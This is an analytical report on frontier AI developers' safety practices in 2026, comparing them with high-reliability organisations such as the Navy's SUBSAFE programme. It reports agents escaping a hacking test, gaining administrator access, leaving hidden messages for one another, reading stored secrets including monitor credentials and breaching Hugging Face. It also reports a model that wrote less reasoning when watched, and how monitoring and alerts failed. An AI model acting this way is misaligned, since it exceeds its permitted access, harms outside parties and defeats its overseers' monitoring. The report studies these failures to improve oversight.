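OpenAI slowed down several times between August and November 2026. It paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that a model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its own researchers had concerns. At the end of November, its leaders wrote that they had also delayed their next flagship model, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026).

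Cancelling a finished model costs far more than publishing a policy, and in this case managers acted on a warning from staff. But the timing makes the decision harder to interpret, because the Hugging Face breach had become public in July and AI executives met at the White House the day after the cancellation. That much scrutiny also gives a company commercial reasons to be careful.

OpenAI also released a version of Astra after its testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. 80,000 Hours reports that the model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. This doesn't mean the model was dangerous, but the people with doubts seem to have carried the burden of proof, as they did on the night before the Challenger launch.

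Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety measures caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

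Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It adds that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, so the products that earn money this quarter arrived on time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, though an index had just added the company, which forces some funds to buy its shares.

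The best reason to believe that the delay is real, also reported in the article, is that Anthropic had disclosed it in October in its filing for the stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Amodei has also written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

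The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the new six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the next model will start from better methods when training begins. Lifland thinks the forecast is slightly too low.

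Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland's group expects the wait to matter more if the company keeps doing it, because it recurs with every model. The wait would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. All these figures depend on one model of how AI will speed up its own development, and nobody has been able to test that model against events.

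The forecasts measure lost speed, though, and don't cover what staff do with the time. Six weeks of good security work could be very valuable even if progress barely slows. Amodei considers the delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic could lose customers because of the delay without the world's most capable AI arriving much later.

### A hundred people in new jobs

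Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the earlier group came mainly from pre-training, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running finished models for users). That group now works on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

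Moving these engineers is the opposite of BP's cuts to training staff at Texas City. It also takes them away from making Anthropic's models more capable or cheaper to run. Moving senior people may matter most, because colleagues are used to listening to them.

Mathur's account mentions no training or assessment for the new work, and Anthropic may or may not provide them. Some staff will need little training. Part of the plan is to improve the data and exercises used to train Anthropic's models, and an engineer from reinforcement learning already knows how those work. An engineer who used to make models run faster has more to learn before deciding which of a model's actions should raise an alarm. The EU code sets qualifications for testers but not for people who build monitoring systems.

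Newcomers also take up experienced colleagues' time. If 100 newcomers each need three hours a week, that comes to 300 hours, or the working week of seven or eight people. Safety teams could get less done than before for the first month or two. Anthropic could find out who is ready by giving each person a realistic task with a known fault in it, such as a log in which a model has quietly switched off a check. A count of transferred staff, like Microsoft's count of engineers, measures only effort.

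### What caused what

A study modelled on Cohn and Wardlaw's study of injuries would compare how thoroughly one AI developer tested its models before launches with strong competition and before those with little.

Without such a comparison, the 2024 launch of GPT-4o is the closest there is to direct evidence that commercial pressure weakened safety work. According to the employees, OpenAI set the launch date first and fitted the tests into the time left. It presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference, so the choice of date may have had a commercial motive. But OpenAI might have made the same decision after a month of testing, and the lack of any known catastrophe from GPT-4o doesn't settle whether it would have.

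Commercial pressure on AI developers is much better established than its effects on safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real", and Chen's memo describes a faster pace from the inside. Steven Adler, a safety researcher whose departure from OpenAI was covered by Fortune (2025), blamed the race between developers more than any one company. Amodei had a reason to stress the danger, since he was arguing for a law that would also bind his competitors, but he was also telling new shareholders about a weakness in his own industry.

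AI developers can have reasons other than profit to hurry. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Managers who believed this would feel pressed for time even if they had no shareholders. Either motive can shorten testing, but regulators should distinguish between them. Fines and lawsuits make haste less profitable, but they would do little to change the mind of someone who thinks coming second is dangerous. A rule that slowed every developer equally would address both motives.

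The delays of 2026 show that managers can still resist commercial pressure, at least while the public is watching. NASA's renewed caution after Challenger did not last. A better test will come when a developer has a strong model ready, a competitor has just launched, and there is no recent scandal in the news.

Outsiders may eventually get the records they need to judge whether commercial pressures have weakened safety work. Anthropic has said it is giving six staff from the independent evaluator METR access much like an employee's. They could record when managers set each launch date, how much testing was planned, and how much was completed. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access depends on company policy, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's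 research is speeding up.

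## How did OpenAI's staff respond to warnings before the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The people in charge on 5 July did not know how significant their colleagues' earlier findings were. There is good evidence that communication failed and that staff misjudged what they saw. OpenAI has published too little to show whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the tests or had a reason to keep them running.

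Evidence this detailed from inside a frontier AI developer is rare, but nearly all of it comes from OpenAI. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, mainly studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside its scope.

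OpenAI also had legal reasons to word its account carefully. WIRED reports that fifteen state attorneys general had asked it to preserve evidence and that Alabama's had subpoenaed it. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should" instead of "could" and accepted that weak escalation had contributed to the incident.

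### Four reasons a warning may not stop a test

Staff may lack the knowledge to understand what they have seen, or may not communicate it to the person who needs to know. They may lack the authority to stop the test, or have an incentive to let it run, such as meeting a deadline. A training course mainly helps with knowledge.

| Date | Knowledge | Communication | Authority | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
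| Late May | Probably failed | Apparently failed | Unknown | Unknown |
| 27 June | Failed | Apparently failed | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5 July | Failed, because of poor communication | Failed | No sign of failure | Unknown |
| 7 July | Failed | Failed | Unknown who approved the restart | Unknown |
| 19 July | Failed at first | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Late May

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. It also saw an agent using what OpenAI now calls a message board, a shared internal service where agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were leaving notes for one another.

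OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told, or whether it considered stopping anything. WIRED asked why staff who knew about the message board had apparently not alerted the executives responsible for security. A spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

This warning may have been the most valuable, because OpenAI was still training the model that later did most of the damage. OpenAI found that training had reinforced unauthorised communication between agents, and that the agents that built a new message board in July had trained while the old one existed. If OpenAI had paused the training in May, the model might not have learned this behaviour, which by July staff could only try to contain.

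### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for ways in. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the message board and moving around the network through the shared service. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

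Their mistake is understandable, since a model taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker. But the responders knew that this one was probing OpenAI's own research environment. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before. OpenAI did not discover this until 5 July.

It is unclear from the word "advised" whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test and chose not to, or could only make a recommendation to the researchers running it, who would have wanted their results. OpenAI hasn't said which. Its employees have described pressure to ship, but nothing published connects that pressure to this decision.

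Stopping the test that day would have cut short the agents' access to the shared service and given staff time to compare their findings with those of the team in May. It might not have prevented the breach, because agents in later tests attacked Hugging Face by a different route.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, a Saturday and a US public holiday, the agents' heavy activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and the company has not explained the delay. Responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials, so they evidently had the authority to take those two steps.

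But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, later confirmed in a post quoted by WIRED that he and his colleagues had not yet learned of the agents' hidden messages. Axios' earlier article *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "cleared the message board" after the outage, which could suggest that the leaders knew about it. OpenAI has since explained that rebuilding the service erased the board as a side effect.

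The leaders did not know that agents had been sharing ways around the restrictions since May. They thought they were dealing with a break-in through a particular flaw, so they blocked that flaw and tightened access. Had they known about the sharing, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents could find another way around them.

OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what evidence they saw.

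### Detection on 19 July

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming a culprit. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

In Forlini's view, OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests.

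At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials. At 14:43, agents began reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day.

Some of that delay occurred because responders only later linked the alert to ExploitGym. OpenAI has not explained how much of the remaining time went to investigating and how much to finding someone who could order a stop.

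In October OpenAI replayed the incident through an expanded monitoring system. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this incident closely, and the next one may look different. An early alert also helps little if staff respond as they did on 27 June.

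### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new rule applies to the most severe alerts from this monitoring, such as a model crossing a critical security boundary. The system pages staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Separately, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity.

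The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to make the case for stopping the Challenger launch. On 27 June, the on-call staff judged that a real port sweep did not justify stopping the test. Responders no longer have that option for severe alerts. They must pause unless the alert is false, even if they think the activity is harmless. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on which alerts OpenAI classes as severe.

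If responders had paused the activity 30 minutes after the first alert on 19 July, they would have acted more than two hours before the agents began reading the secrets. But they did not yet know which activity to pause. They would have needed either a quick way to identify it or permission to stop a whole group of tests at once.

OpenAI also plans to decide who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, and approve a restart. The plan suggests that these powers were unclear before, though a company might write them down after any serious incident. The rule on restarts may be the most useful part, because the restart on 7 July gave the agents a second chance. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signals.

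### The escape of 20 September

Another agent reached the internet on 20 September, during training. The monitoring system detected this in about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. An automatic stop had failed, so staff shut the run down by hand (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*).

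It is unclear from these accounts whether the 30-minute rule applied to this alert. If it did, staff missed the deadline by about two hours; otherwise, OpenAI's definition of a severe alert was probably too narrow, since an agent had escaped onto the internet. OpenAI revised its response procedures and paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. This was the second such pause (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*), and it came after the security upgrades that followed the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

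A faster response is possible. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, detected unusual data transfers while testing an OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. That incident may have been simpler to contain.

According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI has had a central system called Control Room since November that can halt a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When staff rather than software make that decision, their judgement is now likely to be the slowest step.

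### Training people to pause

OpenAI's technical report describes no training for the staff who must apply the rule. They would need to know what each test allows a model to do to tell an escape from a permitted action. They also need practice at reading misleading evidence. Mediafax reports that OpenAI misread alerts in some cases around the September incident. When an agent had not obtained the information it was searching for, OpenAI took this as a sign that the agent had failed to get out, although it had contacted an outside service.

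In a drill, a developer could give responders the logs from 27 June, mixed with logs from harmless tests, and allow them 30 minutes for each set. Anyone who can't clear a harmless test in time should pause it, and the examiner should mark that as correct so that the drill doesn't teach people to guess. Responders should also have to find the right job and actually stop it, and the drill should sometimes take place at night.

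The researchers who designed a test usually know best whether an alert is false, but they also lose the most from a pause. The rule gives research teams a part in the decision. It would be safer for them to explain the test and for someone from security or safety to decide.

### What false alarms could do to the rule

Suppose OpenAI's monitors send ten severe alerts a week, one in 100 is real, and ten people take turns responding. Each person handles one alert a week and meets a real one about once every two years. If the team clears half of the false alarms within 30 minutes, it will pause work unnecessarily about 50 times for every needed pause. OpenAI's technical report gives no false-alarm rate, so the true figures could be much better or worse.

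After a year of this, a responder might start to accept "probably false" where the rule requires a conclusive answer. Researchers who have lost several nights' work would welcome that, and nothing bad would happen for a long time, which is how normalisation of deviance begins. The responder might be right about nearly every alert, which would make the habit harder to challenge.

OpenAI screens in stages to limit false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first stage that allows some false alarms and later stages that examine the flagged cases more closely. This should spare responders many needless alerts, but the later stages can also filter out a real warning.

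It would also help if researchers could resume a paused job from where it stopped, so that a false alarm lost them about an hour of computing. If they must start again, they will press responders to clear alerts quickly. Control Room, as Raj describes it, terminates a job and cuts it off from further model output. That is the right response to a real escape, but a responder who is unsure after 30 minutes would find it easier to choose a pause that colleagues could undo in the morning.

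## What do high-reliability organisations do, and can AI developers copy them?

High-reliability organisations run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. They train constantly, study small errors closely and, in an emergency, let whoever knows most about the problem decide. AI developers could copy many of these practices now, especially for containing a model and shutting it down. They can't yet certify a finished product as these organisations do, because there is no agreement on what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe. Nearly all the evidence on these practices comes from the military, nuclear power, aviation and hospitals, and even there it is unclear how much of the good safety record is due to them.

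### The Berkeley studies

In 1984 Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did dangerous work but had few accidents. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts how La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, arranged fieldwork aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers. The team also studied the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Roberts says in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first because the researchers did not yet know enough about the work to ask good questions.

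*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity the team had studied, with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and the researchers had expected the crew to follow the rules strictly. They were surprised by how flexible the daily work was. The operation was also so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely.

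During routine work on the aircraft carriers, decisions went through the chain of command. When the pace rose or something went wrong, the people with the relevant expertise made the decisions, whatever their rank. Managers watched and intervened only when they saw something about to go wrong. Crew members also observed one another's work under a "buddy system".

Training was continuous because it kept technical skills fresh, taught people to recognise hazards, and gave colleagues reasons to trust one another. That trust matters when a senior officer has to accept a junior's judgement within seconds.

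Expertise here means knowledge of the problem at hand, which the most senior person may lack. Crew resource management exists because airline crews had deferred to captains who were making mistakes.

### Five habits

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised this research as five habits. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists practices that go with each habit. The last column of the table gives possible adaptations for an AI developer.

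| Habit | Practice in high-reliability organisations | Possible version at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff report every mistake, and treat a quiet spell as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough | After a week without alerts, plant a fault and see who finds it |
| Reluctance to simplify | People with different training offer competing explanations of the same event | Ask a security engineer and a researcher to explain an odd score before anyone calls it a bug |
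| Sensitivity to operations | A small group always keeps track of the whole operation | Give one team a live view of every test that is running |
| Commitment to resilience | Teams practise forming new groups and improvising | Run a drill in which the usual way of stopping a job fails |
| Deference to expertise | Anyone can halt operations, and news of an anomaly spreads widely | Let the on-call engineer stop a test without the permission of the researcher running it |

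The third and fifth habits address what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. One team knew in May that agents were leaving messages for one another, but the people leading the response in July did not. Giving a small group a view of all the tests seems more practical than sending every anomaly report to everyone, which would probably fail at a company of OpenAI's size because staff would stop reading the reports.

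### How SUBSAFE works

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a more exact model, because its rules specify who must do what before a submarine goes to sea. The Navy created it two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard.

Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) how the Navy thinks the submarine *Thresher* was lost. She had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that this did not delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard, a rate that implies more than 400 bad joints across the submarine. At least one joint probably failed. Seawater then short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice probably blocked the air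 pipes used to force water out of the ballast tanks.

SUBSAFE has two aims, which are to keep water out of the hull and to bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Certification works as follows:

1. Engineers define a boundary around every part that matters to those two aims.
2. Workers sign a record of what they did to each part, including the materials and test results. Without that record the Navy won't certify the part, however good the work was.
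3. Auditors compare a sample of the records with the equipment.
4. The manager of the submarine's programme presents the evidence to a certifying official. The technical authority and the safety office must both agree, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.
5. The submarine goes on sea trials, often with its designers and senior managers aboard, and the Navy reviews the evidence again before allowing unrestricted use.

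Anyone who later works on a part inside the boundary must sign for the job and restore the part to its certified condition. Boeing had a similar rule for the door panel that blew out in 2024, but nobody created the required record. The Navy has more ways to catch such a lapse because it audits both each submarine and the organisations that do the work. A repair firm must pass an audit every two years to stay authorised.

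*The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards* (Schaffer, 2015) reports that everyone from new workers to three-star admirals takes annual training and must pass an exam. They watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. In 2011 the daughter of a *Thresher* crew member spoke at the anniversary event. Sullivan believes this training sustains the culture, but gives no measurement of its effect.

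The programme has had lapses. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent safety and quality office, whose audits found discrepancies. After these findings and several component failures, senior experts reviewed the programme. They found complacency after years of success, and staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. Schaffer describes later problems with suppliers. Pipe distributors skipped tests after misreading a change in a commercial standard, which the Navy's own inspectors also misread. Another supplier falsified its records, and its owner went to prison.

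### Did SUBSAFE cover the *Scorpion*?

*Scorpion* sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Kroll and colleagues call her a ship covered by SUBSAFE, while Sullivan told Congress that she was not certified. *Submiss* (Bradley, 1999), an article printed in the Congressional Record, quotes Navy memos showing that the Navy intended to certify her but had postponed much of the work. A month before she sank, it did not expect to finish until 1974. She therefore belonged to the fleet that SUBSAFE was meant to protect but had never met its standard, and Sullivan's claim that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine is correct.

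The Navy postponed the work because it wanted submarines back at sea sooner and its shipyards were short of capacity. A standard overhaul took almost two years and cost more than $20 million. *Scorpion* got eight months and $3.2 million, of which $2.3 million went on her reactor. To compensate, the Navy limited how deep she could dive, but she went to sea without a working emergency system for blowing water out of her tanks.

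It is uncertain whether the missing safety work sank the submarine. A Navy court of inquiry decided that it had nothing to do with the loss, and Sullivan agrees. Bradley thinks that a small flood may have started a chain of failures from which the weakened submarine could not recover. A 1970 study for the Navy pointed to a battery accident. Since the official cause was still "unknown" when Bradley wrote, the Navy seems too confident that SUBSAFE would have made no difference. Even if the Navy is right, production pressure had overridden SUBSAFE within four years of the disaster that led to it.

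The loss record supports SUBSAFE, though less strongly than the usual comparison suggests. Of the 16 non-combat losses before the programme, 13 happened before the end of 1944. In the 18 years before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost six or seven more by 2003, but it lost only *Scorpion*. If the underlying rate had not changed, a record this good would occur by chance about 1% of the time, or 7% if we leave out *Thresher* because her loss prompted the programme. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE probably deserves much of the credit, but not all.

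### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from Three Mile Island that some systems will produce accidents sooner or later, however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity), and faults spread before anyone can understand them (tight coupling). Backups may not help, since they add parts and can encourage people to take risks. Challenger's managers were reassured by the second O-ring in each joint, but the failure of the first caused the second to fail.

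Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied Perrow's ideas to nuclear weapons and found many near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, later thought to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm system was meant to improve safety, but it created a danger at an airfield in Wisconsin, where the wrong alarm rang and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off, believing that war had begun. Someone drove onto the runway to stop them.

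Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that such cases can support either side, because one reader sees luck where another sees a robust defence. They also find that Perrow's theory predicts accidents badly. Perrow ranked nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Oil refineries and mines, which he ranked lower, have had many more accidents. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems partly by their accident records, which would make his argument circular.

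Their equally serious objection to the Berkeley team is that some of the safety the team credited to good habits may have come from slack in the systems it studied. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The aircraft carriers also had slack, because the researchers visited in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft.

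An AI developer can also design for loose coupling by giving each test its own network, limiting how many agents run at once, and leaving time between training a model and letting other systems depend on it. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but a shared service connected them.

Leveson and colleagues also argue that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but reliable parts can combine to cause harm. For example, a model might refuse every request to write a complete computer virus, while a planning tool correctly divides large jobs into small ones. Each would pass its own tests. But a criminal could use the planning tool to split the virus into 30 harmless-looking requests, and the model would complete them all. To find this problem, developers would have to test the two together, however practised they were at running the separate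 tests.

### The weakness of studying successes

The Berkeley team studied organisations it already considered reliable, and Roberts acknowledges that most later researchers have done the same. This makes it hard to tell which habits matter. If organisations with bad accident records often train constantly too, we learn little from finding constant training on a safe carrier. A stronger study would compare safe and unsafe organisations doing similar work, or follow many organisations before anyone knew which would have accidents.

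Some habits may survive for no good reason. Roberts retells a story, probably invented, about an officer who saw a member of a gun crew stand to one side with his arm out and fist clenched whenever the gun fired. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man was holding the horses. An AI company that copied an aircraft carrier's routines could easily copy a habit like this.

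The team also studied parts of larger organisations. Diablo Canyon belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric, whose gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people. So a company can run one dangerous operation well and another badly. Similarly, a careful team of model testers is weak evidence that the company's security staff, or the executives who receive the test results, are careful too.

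### What hospitals achieved

Hospitals have made the largest effort to adopt the five habits. Genesis Health System, which ran five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years. It counted an event as serious if staff departed from the standard of care and the patient suffered more than minor, temporary harm.

That result is remarkable if it reflects what happened to patients. But the count depends on what staff report and how the hospital classifies it, and "standard of care" leaves room for judgement. A hospital that encourages staff to admit mistakes should expect its count to rise at first. One hospital group's record also can't show what would have happened without the programme. In the randomised trial of surgical team training by Duclos and colleagues, deaths fell in the untrained hospitals too.

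*Safety III*, a paper that compares approaches to safety, reports that hospitals have made limited progress in reducing preventable harm since 1999, outside a few targeted areas. High-reliability habits may still help where hospitals apply them well, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for SUBSAFE.

### The argument over AI

Dietterich wants AI and the people who use it to form a high-reliability organisation, because powerful technology magnifies human mistakes. Where this is impossible, he thinks nobody should use the AI. He gives the example of police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events, found 234 wanted people and got 2,451 false alarms. Officers could manage that error rate if they had time to check each match, but not when facing someone who may be armed.

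Kroll and colleagues add that AI is not so new that its developers must invent safety from scratch. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have also urged AI developers to learn from high-reliability organisations. David Robinson's call for nuclear-style care at OpenAI depends on the same idea.

Sceptics within AI safety reply that checklists work in aviation and medicine because people there know what to put on them. If a developer imports expensive routines that don't fit its work, staff will notice that they achieve nothing, start skipping them, and learn to ignore safety rules. This seems a real danger, but it is a better argument for choosing practices carefully than for rejecting them all.

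How well a practice transfers depends on five conditions that the older organisations mostly met.

Stable technology is the condition that AI developers meet least, because a new model may have abilities that the previous year's tests did not cover. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme worked even though the Navy changed its criteria 37 times in the first 11 years, but the physics of a flooding hull stayed the same throughout.

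AI developers understand some hazards well, such as stolen model weights or an agent that escapes from its test environment, but they disagree about others, including how likely a model is to pursue hidden goals. Members of high-reliability organisations agree on what a disaster would look like, even when they are preparing for failures they have never seen. Staff at AI companies often don't agree on this, and it is hard to build shared habits around a danger that some of them don't believe is real.

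Feedback is also slower in AI development. A mistake on a flight deck is visible within seconds, but a flaw in a model may do harm months later and far away. Drills with planted faults can give staff some of the practice they miss. They can't recreate the personal risk that an engineer takes when he sails on the submarine he designed, because the people who build an AI model are seldom the ones most harmed when it fails.

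The fourth condition is that safety ranks above output. In the definition Roberts quotes from Rochlin, a high-reliability organisation can't easily trade a little safety for more capacity, and avoids learning by trial and error because "the first error will be the last trial". OpenAI does nearly the opposite when it releases models and improves the safeguards as problems appear. The older organisations also struggled to put safety first, as *Scorpion* shows. Roberts describes research suggesting that the best of them bargain continually over priorities and reward both safety and efficiency. Some people doubt that this can work at a technology company, where staff told to pursue both speed and reliability may use each as an excuse for neglecting the other.

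Finally, outsiders inspected the older organisations. American nuclear operators have reviewed one another's plants through an industry institute since Three Mile Island. The EU's AI Office now oversees AI developers, and METR's staff are to work inside Anthropic, but rival developers don't inspect one another. Governments and companies could change this condition faster than the other four.

NASA's experience is a warning about delay, because it waited almost 40 years to look closely at SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. It began comparing its methods with SUBSAFE's in August 2002, and that December NASA (2002) listed practices it might adopt, including the Navy's way of checking compliance. Navy engineers visited the Kennedy Space Center in January 2003. Columbia broke up a few weeks later, before the agencies could finish the exchange, so the attempt provides little evidence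 about whether SUBSAFE would work in other organisations.

### What an AI developer could copy now

A practice is ready to use if it works without a theory of how models behave.

| Practice | Ready now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed records of each test and each change to a model | Yes | Staff need only record what they did |
| A safety officer whose refusal stops a release | Yes | The company can grant this power whenever it likes |
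| Yearly training and an exam based on past incidents | Yes | The GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face breach supply the cases |
| Fresh certification after every significant change | Partly | Nobody knows how small a change is safe to ignore |
| Certification that a model has no dangerous hidden goals | No | There is no agreed test or pass mark |
| AI that watches staff for overconfidence and halts their work, as Dietterich proposes | No | The developer would first need good reason to trust the AI |

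SUBSAFE's narrow scope may be its most useful feature for AI. A developer could set up a similar programme to keep a model inside its permitted boundary and to stop it if it gets out. Engineers can collect hard evidence for both aims by listing every connection from a test environment to the internet, trying to break through each one, and timing a shutdown. The programme would not assess whether the model is honest or gives good medical advice, but it would cover the failures that led to the Hugging Face breach.

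Such a programme should give approvers less flexibility than the carrier crews had. Researchers in the Berkeley tradition think front-line workers must sometimes improvise, or even break a foolish rule, to keep an operation safe. That makes sense for an on-call engineer who can't wait for a committee while an agent moves through the network. But an approver has time to get missing evidence, so a release with an incomplete record can wait, as a submarine would wait in port.

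## How can managers tell that safety is slipping?

Managers can't rely on any single measure to detect that safety is slipping. Staff surveys modestly predict injuries, but past injuries also change how staff answer. Staff who report fewer mistakes may be making fewer, or may have become afraid to report them. Managers can learn more by comparing several measures and letting outsiders check them. Nearly all the evidence on surveys and reporting comes from factories, hospitals, aviation and nuclear power. The evidence from AI developers consists mainly of a few outside reviews and some disputes over what staff are allowed to say.

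### What staff surveys predict

Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) pooled studies from many industries that compared surveys of safety climate with injuries, as did *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010). *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites and compared their answers with each site's operating record.

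Some results in the table are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. A negative number means better survey answers went with fewer injuries or shutdowns. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that better-than-average answers go with a better-than-average record, assuming both follow bell curves. With no link, that chance would be 50%.

| Study | Comparison | Correlation | Chance |
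|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | A group's climate and its injuries | −0.39 | 63% |
| Christian and colleagues | One worker's view and that worker's injuries | −0.14 | 54% |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's climate and its later injuries | −0.24 | 58% |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's injuries and its later climate | −0.29 | 59% |
| Morrow and colleagues | A nuclear site's score and its emergency shutdowns that year | −0.37 | 62% |
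| Morrow and colleagues | A nuclear site's score and its emergency shutdowns the next year | −0.27 | 59% |

About two in five teams with good survey answers do not have a good injury record. Team averages are still far more informative than one person's answers, partly because averaging removes individual quirks and partly because a single worker is rarely hurt.
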